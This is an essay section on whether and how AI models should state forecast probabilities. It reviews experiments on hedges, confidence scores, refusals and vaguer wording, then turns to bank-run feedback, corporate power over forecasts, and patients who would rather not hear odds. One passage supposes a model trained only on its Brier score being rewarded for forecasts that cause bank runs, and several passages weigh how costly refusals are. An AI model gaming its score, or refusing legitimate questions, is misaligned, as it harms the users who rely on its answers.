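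People who publish official statistics face a similar problem, because they often worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text said that 1,484,000 people were out of work. Some participants also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

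On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 when the text mentioned no uncertainty, 4.3 when it gave the range and 3.5 when it expressed the uncertainty in a sentence. Van der Bles and colleagues pooled four experiments and found that the sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and the range by 0.15. The sentence lowered trust in the people behind the number by 0.21 standard deviations, and the range hardly lowered it.

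The sentence may have done worse than the range partly because it gave less information. The range shows that the error is at most about 5 percent either way, while "somewhat higher or lower" doesn't say how large it could be. But a second experiment suggests that readers pay little attention to size. Halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed, and neither did changing "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". A model that gives one forecast as "34 to 36 percent" and another as "20 to 50" may need to explain that the second rests on much weaker evidence.

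In the last experiment, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real BBC News article on unemployment in October 2019. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the estimate of 3.9% thought the figure less certain than other readers did, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. All these experiments concerned existing facts, so they resemble estimating a hidden number more than forecasting.

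### How people read "likely"

Another disadvantage of words such as "likely" is that people differ considerably in what they take them to mean, as a large body of research cited by Van der Bles and colleagues shows. If a model's forecast is that a strike is "unlikely", one traveller may therefore think of 5 percent and another of 35.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on a model's answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. The table shows some of the results.

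| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the figures are multiples of 4 percent, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be chance. The gap between "not sure" and "most likely" is unlikely to be chance, and it is a problem for forecasts. If three candidates have chances of 40, 35 and 25 percent, the first is "most likely" to win but will probably lose. Most people who read that phrase would still rely on the answer, but hardly anyone would use the information if the answer were "I'm not sure, maybe it's the first candidate". "I'm not sure" was the most common hedge in the chat models' output.

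Numbers can be misread too. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people about confidence scores on chatbot answers. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. A reply that gives a 35 percent chance of a strike and is labelled "85% confidence" would therefore probably confuse readers.

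### Hedges on right and wrong answers

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For one group, half the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong.

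| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

Hedging answers with "I'm not sure" made people more accurate and less keen to use the system. The system was right only half the time, so almost any reason to doubt it was useful, even one that appeared at random. Participants who saw hedges on some answers did about as well on the answers without them, so the hedges may have made them more careful in general. If the system had been right 95 percent of the time, the same doubt could easily have made them less accurate.

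The last row is the closest this experiment came to testing silence. People without AI did about as well as those who saw "I'm not sure", and they took less time than people who saw answers without hedges. They said they had used their own internet search 93 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent in the group without hedges. Silence works well when people have time to search and the answer can be found, which is true of a fact about a disease but not of whether there will be a strike next month.

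Hedges are more useful when they appear only on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) first placed hedges only on an AI's wrong answers, using knowledge that a real system wouldn't have. People accepted 34 percent of those answers, down from 59 percent without hedges, and their acceptance of right answers didn't change significantly. The researchers then used a more realistic method, which put 69 percent of the hedges on wrong answers and the rest on right ones. Acceptance of the hedged wrong answers fell from 57 to 41 percent, which could be chance, while acceptance of the hedged right answers fell from 87 to 49 percent.

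At face value, these figures imply that 100 such hedges would save people from about 11 wrong answers and lose them about 11 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missed right one. A developer could improve the ratio only by making the model better at identifying its wrong answers.

A model's internal confidence is often a better guide to whether its answer is right than the explanation it gives users. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75 to 78 percent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50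 percent by chance. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of always matching the wording to the model's confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", by selecting the trials in which the two happened to match. People judged the model's answers more accurately in these trials, but their own answers were no more accurate. The questions were multiple-choice with four options, so people who knew the model's choice was probably wrong still had three others to choose from. On a yes-or-no question, doubting one answer points to the other. With a probability for each option, people would have known which one to try next.

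### Numbers, labels and highlighting

Two trials from 2026 tested numerical estimates, and neither found much benefit. In the larger one, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, maths or medicine. Different groups saw a confidence percentage, a verbal label, cautious or confident wording, information about sources, or nothing extra. The indicators slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy the answer seemed, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

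This is the largest comparison of numbers and words so far, but it measured people's impressions rather than decisions such as what a traveller should buy. The result suggests that a single mistake can outweigh any confidence label. One interviewee said that a wrong answer given with high confidence would probably make them stop using AI altogether, while most found a right answer given with low confidence merely confusing.

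Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of them wrong. One group saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw uncertain words highlighted, and the last saw no uncertainty information. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more, and scores for each step made them check other sources less. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues acknowledge that the models' scores were often too confident on wrong answers. The trial is therefore a fair test of scores like those, but it is weak evidence about what well-calibrated probabilities could do.

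### "I am unable to answer that question"

People dislike refusals even more than wrong answers. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate an AI's responses to 18 general questions. The responses included true answers, false answers that the researchers had prepared and, depending on the group, zero, two or four refusals. Participants could tell on average that the false answers were less accurate, but they still found them more satisfying than refusals. On a five-point scale, the reported average satisfaction was roughly 1.6 points higher for false answers than for refusals, and about 0.75 points higher for true answers than for false ones.

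Ratings like these would be a bad guide for training. A developer who rewarded a model for satisfying these participants would teach it that inventing an answer is better than abstaining, whereas right-or-wrong grading at least marks both as equally bad.

Giving a reason for refusing made people more satisfied with the refusals, at least when there were few of them. When the AI refused in two of the 18 responses, adding that it had found too little information, or conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused in four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Refusing also didn't make the AI's other answers seem more accurate, so people won't necessarily notice that a model is being cautious.

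Nahar and colleagues tested refusal rates of at most four in 18, but a model that abstains enough to be reliable may refuse far more often. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which cutting a model's error rate from 25 to 5 percent means losing more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, such a model would go from 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones to fewer than 38 right and about two wrong, and it would refuse at least 60.

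Their experiment has two relevant limits. Participants had nothing at stake and didn't learn during the session which answers were false, so believing a false answer did them no harm. The questions also had known answers, which makes "I am unable to answer" look like a failure. People might be more forgiving of "I don't know" when nobody else knows either.

A model can also leave out only the doubtful part of an answer, or make it vaguer. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested both with 148 people. Where an answer wrongly said that a man moved to Paris in 1950, one version removed the claim and another said that he moved "to another country in the 1950s". People trusted both versions more than one that highlighted the doubtful words, and thought the answers were just as good. Like a range, the vaguer version gives up detail for a better chance of being right. But Do and Geyer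 used human labels to decide which claims were false. A real system would also blur some true claims, and readers would have no way to tell.

### Do people forecast better with a model's help?

Only one of these experiments with AI asked people about the future. In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six questions about the end of the year, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo model that was told to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, but it was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had a much older model that was told not to forecast.

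People with the good assistant had errors 24 percent smaller than the control group's, and people with the bad one had errors 28 percent smaller. The difference between the two assistants could be chance, and it depended heavily on a question about the Bitcoin network. Without that question, errors were 41 percent smaller with the good assistant and 29 percent smaller with the bad one.

It seems odd that a deliberately bad forecaster helped at all. Its forecast on the migration question was nearly six times the true figure, but people who used it did about as well on that question as the control group, so they can't simply have copied it. They may have gained more on other questions, where many people don't know even the right order of magnitude. For example, almost any informed figure for the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide is better than a wild guess.

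The comparison has a serious flaw as evidence on whether models should forecast or decline. The control model declined to forecast, but it was also much weaker, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the forecasts rather than from a better model. People might have done nearly as well if GPT-4 Turbo had discussed the evidence but withheld its figures.

Many people consulting the same model could also start making the same mistakes. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign that the assistants made the group's combined forecast worse. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for models' shared errors in Metaculus forecasts and didn't find that the errors had spread to the forecasters there. But these forecasters are experienced and care about calibration, so they may resist a model's errors better than most people would.

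### Comparisons nobody has run

The trials together cover numbers, words and silence, but none compares all three on questions about the future.

| Experiment | Number | Words | No answer | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | No | Yes | A group without AI | Correct answers |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Yes | Not tested separately | From a weaker model | Forecast error |
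| Do and Geyer | No | Vaguer wording | For parts of an answer | Trust |
| Warren and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Impressions |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Correct answers and checking |
| Nahar and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Satisfaction |

No study seems to have given one group a sound forecast as "35 percent" and another group the same forecast as "probably not", told a third group that nobody can know yet, and measured what their decisions cost them. In a simple trial based on the strike example, participants would start with some money, choose whether to pay for protection, and lose more than its price if they went without it and the strike happened. A fourth group could be told that nobody knows yet but that a ballot next week will settle it, to test whether a helpful abstention leads people to better evidence.

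Such a trial would need many different events, since one strike can't show whether a forecast was good. It would also need to vary the quality of the forecasts. If people act on a poor "35 percent" as readily as on a good one, a developer has more reason to hold back weak forecasts. Researchers also haven't tested whether people accept "I don't know" more readily about a future event than about a fact they could look up, or whether they learn over months of use how far to trust a model's numbers.

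### When a forecast changes the outcome

Even a forecast that people understand can do harm by changing what it predicts. Researchers call this performative prediction, and a bank run is one example. Suppose a healthy bank, like all banks, has lent out most of its deposits. It can't repay everyone at once and will fail if a fifth of its depositors withdraw their money in the same week. Each depositor is willing to leave their money in the bank unless they expect many others to withdraw theirs.

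Suppose many of these depositors ask the same chatbot how likely the bank is to fail this month. The table gives invented figures for the effect of its answer.

| Forecast | Chance of failure once depositors have heard it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 97% | 97% |

A public forecast of a 20 percent risk that the bank will fail becomes wrong because it frightens enough people to raise the risk to 40 percent. Correcting the forecast to 40 percent would raise the risk again. Of the four forecasts, only 5 percent and 97 percent stay accurate. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the bank will probably survive after the first and almost certainly fail after the second.

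The Brier score, on which lower is better, favours the forecast that causes a bank run. A calibrated forecast of *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0475 at 5 percent and 0.0291 at 97 percent. A developer who trained a model only to improve its score could end up rewarding it for causing bank runs, because a run that is almost certain is easier to predict than one that is merely unlikely.

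A forecast can also lead people to prevent the event it predicts. If a model puts the chance of a rail strike at 80 percent and the government responds by raising its pay offer, the strike may not happen. The forecast would then get a poor Brier score of 0.64, although it may have been more useful than any other forecast.

Most forecasts don't have effects like these. A traveller who buys protection against a strike doesn't make the strike more likely. The effect requires a large audience whose actions influence the outcome. A chatbot can have such an audience even though each conversation is private, since thousands of depositors may ask the same question on the same day.

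Refusing to forecast a bank run doesn't fully solve the problem. If a model usually discusses how safe banks are but refuses for one of them, depositors will infer that the bank is in trouble. If it is, the refusal protects the bank but harms the depositors who find out last. To avoid singling out one bank, a model could give no probability of a run for any bank, but explain how much of a deposit the state guarantees and where to find the bank's published accounts. Someone with savings above the guaranteed limit can use that information whatever the risk is.

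### Who makes the forecasts

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that prediction gives power to whoever makes it. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes her as saying that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is "to make them be there". Harford adds that people often make predictions to shape the future, and does not find it reassuring that some of the world's most powerful companies control the AI systems.

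For example, if a lender turns down a loan applicant because it predicts they won't repay, nobody finds out whether they would have repaid, so no outcome can prove the prediction wrong.

Declining to forecast for ordinary users wouldn't take this power away, though. An insurer that sells protection against strikes will estimate their probability whatever chatbots do. If a chatbot tells a traveller that "nobody can know", only the insurer has an estimate, and the traveller can't tell whether the price is fair.

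That reply doesn't cover a company that slants the forecasts it gives to millions of people, for example about a law that would restrict the company. A small bias would be very hard to find, since it can take thousands of events to detect an error of two percentage points. Outsiders would have a better chance of finding it if the company published its forecasts and the reasons for them, and if users could compare those forecasts with ones from other companies' systems.

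### The value of working it out yourself

Harford's second objection applies even if the systems are accurate and nobody misuses them. Working out a forecast is often more useful than the resulting number, and people who leave it to a model miss that thinking, just as they miss the thinking that goes into drafts when a model writes their essay. A good planning exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Harford presumes this is because forecasting well requires an open mind.

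The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives this some support, since people without AI nearly always did their own research and answered more accurately than people who saw unhedged AI answers. But the researchers paid participants to answer, and the AI was wrong half the time. A traveller with ten minutes to book a ticket won't hold a planning exercise if the model answers "I don't know", and will probably keep their original guess of 10 percent.

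A ministry planning for a year of rail strikes has more time and more to learn. A model can help without taking over by asking officials for their own estimates before giving its own, then discussing why they differ. Giving its number too early could anchor the officials to it. The assistants in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues let people test their own reasoning in conversation, but the researchers didn't check whether anyone forecast better afterwards without help, so it is still unclear whether these conversations teach people to forecast.

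### Patients who don't want their odds

Some people would rather not know the odds. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a difficult diagnosis who may want to talk about their situation without hearing how likely a treatment is to work. A well-calibrated estimate of 15 percent could distress them and serve no purpose if they have already chosen the treatment.

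But silence can harm a patient who still has to choose. Suppose a treatment causes six weeks of severe sickness and, if it works, adds a year of life. A patient who counts each week of sickness as a week lost should accept the treatment if its chance of working is above about 12 percent. If they believe the chance is 50 percent when it is really 5, they may accept the treatment and lose six of their last good weeks because nobody corrected them.

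Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", and that Claude should treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. They also want it to care about people's wellbeing without being paternalistic or dishonest. Both aims favour letting the patient decide how much to hear. The model can ask early on whether they would like figures, a general idea such as "months rather than years", or neither. It should ask in the same way however good or bad the odds are, because if it asked only before bad news, patients could guess the news from the question.

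The patient's wish limits what a model should volunteer, but it doesn't justify a false answer. If good survival statistics exist, "nobody can know" is misleading, even as a kindness. The model can truthfully say, "There are figures for this, and I can go through them whenever you like," which leaves the choice to the patient. If the patient then mentions having to decide about the treatment by Friday, the model should say that the figures are relevant to that decision and ask again whether the patient wants to hear them.
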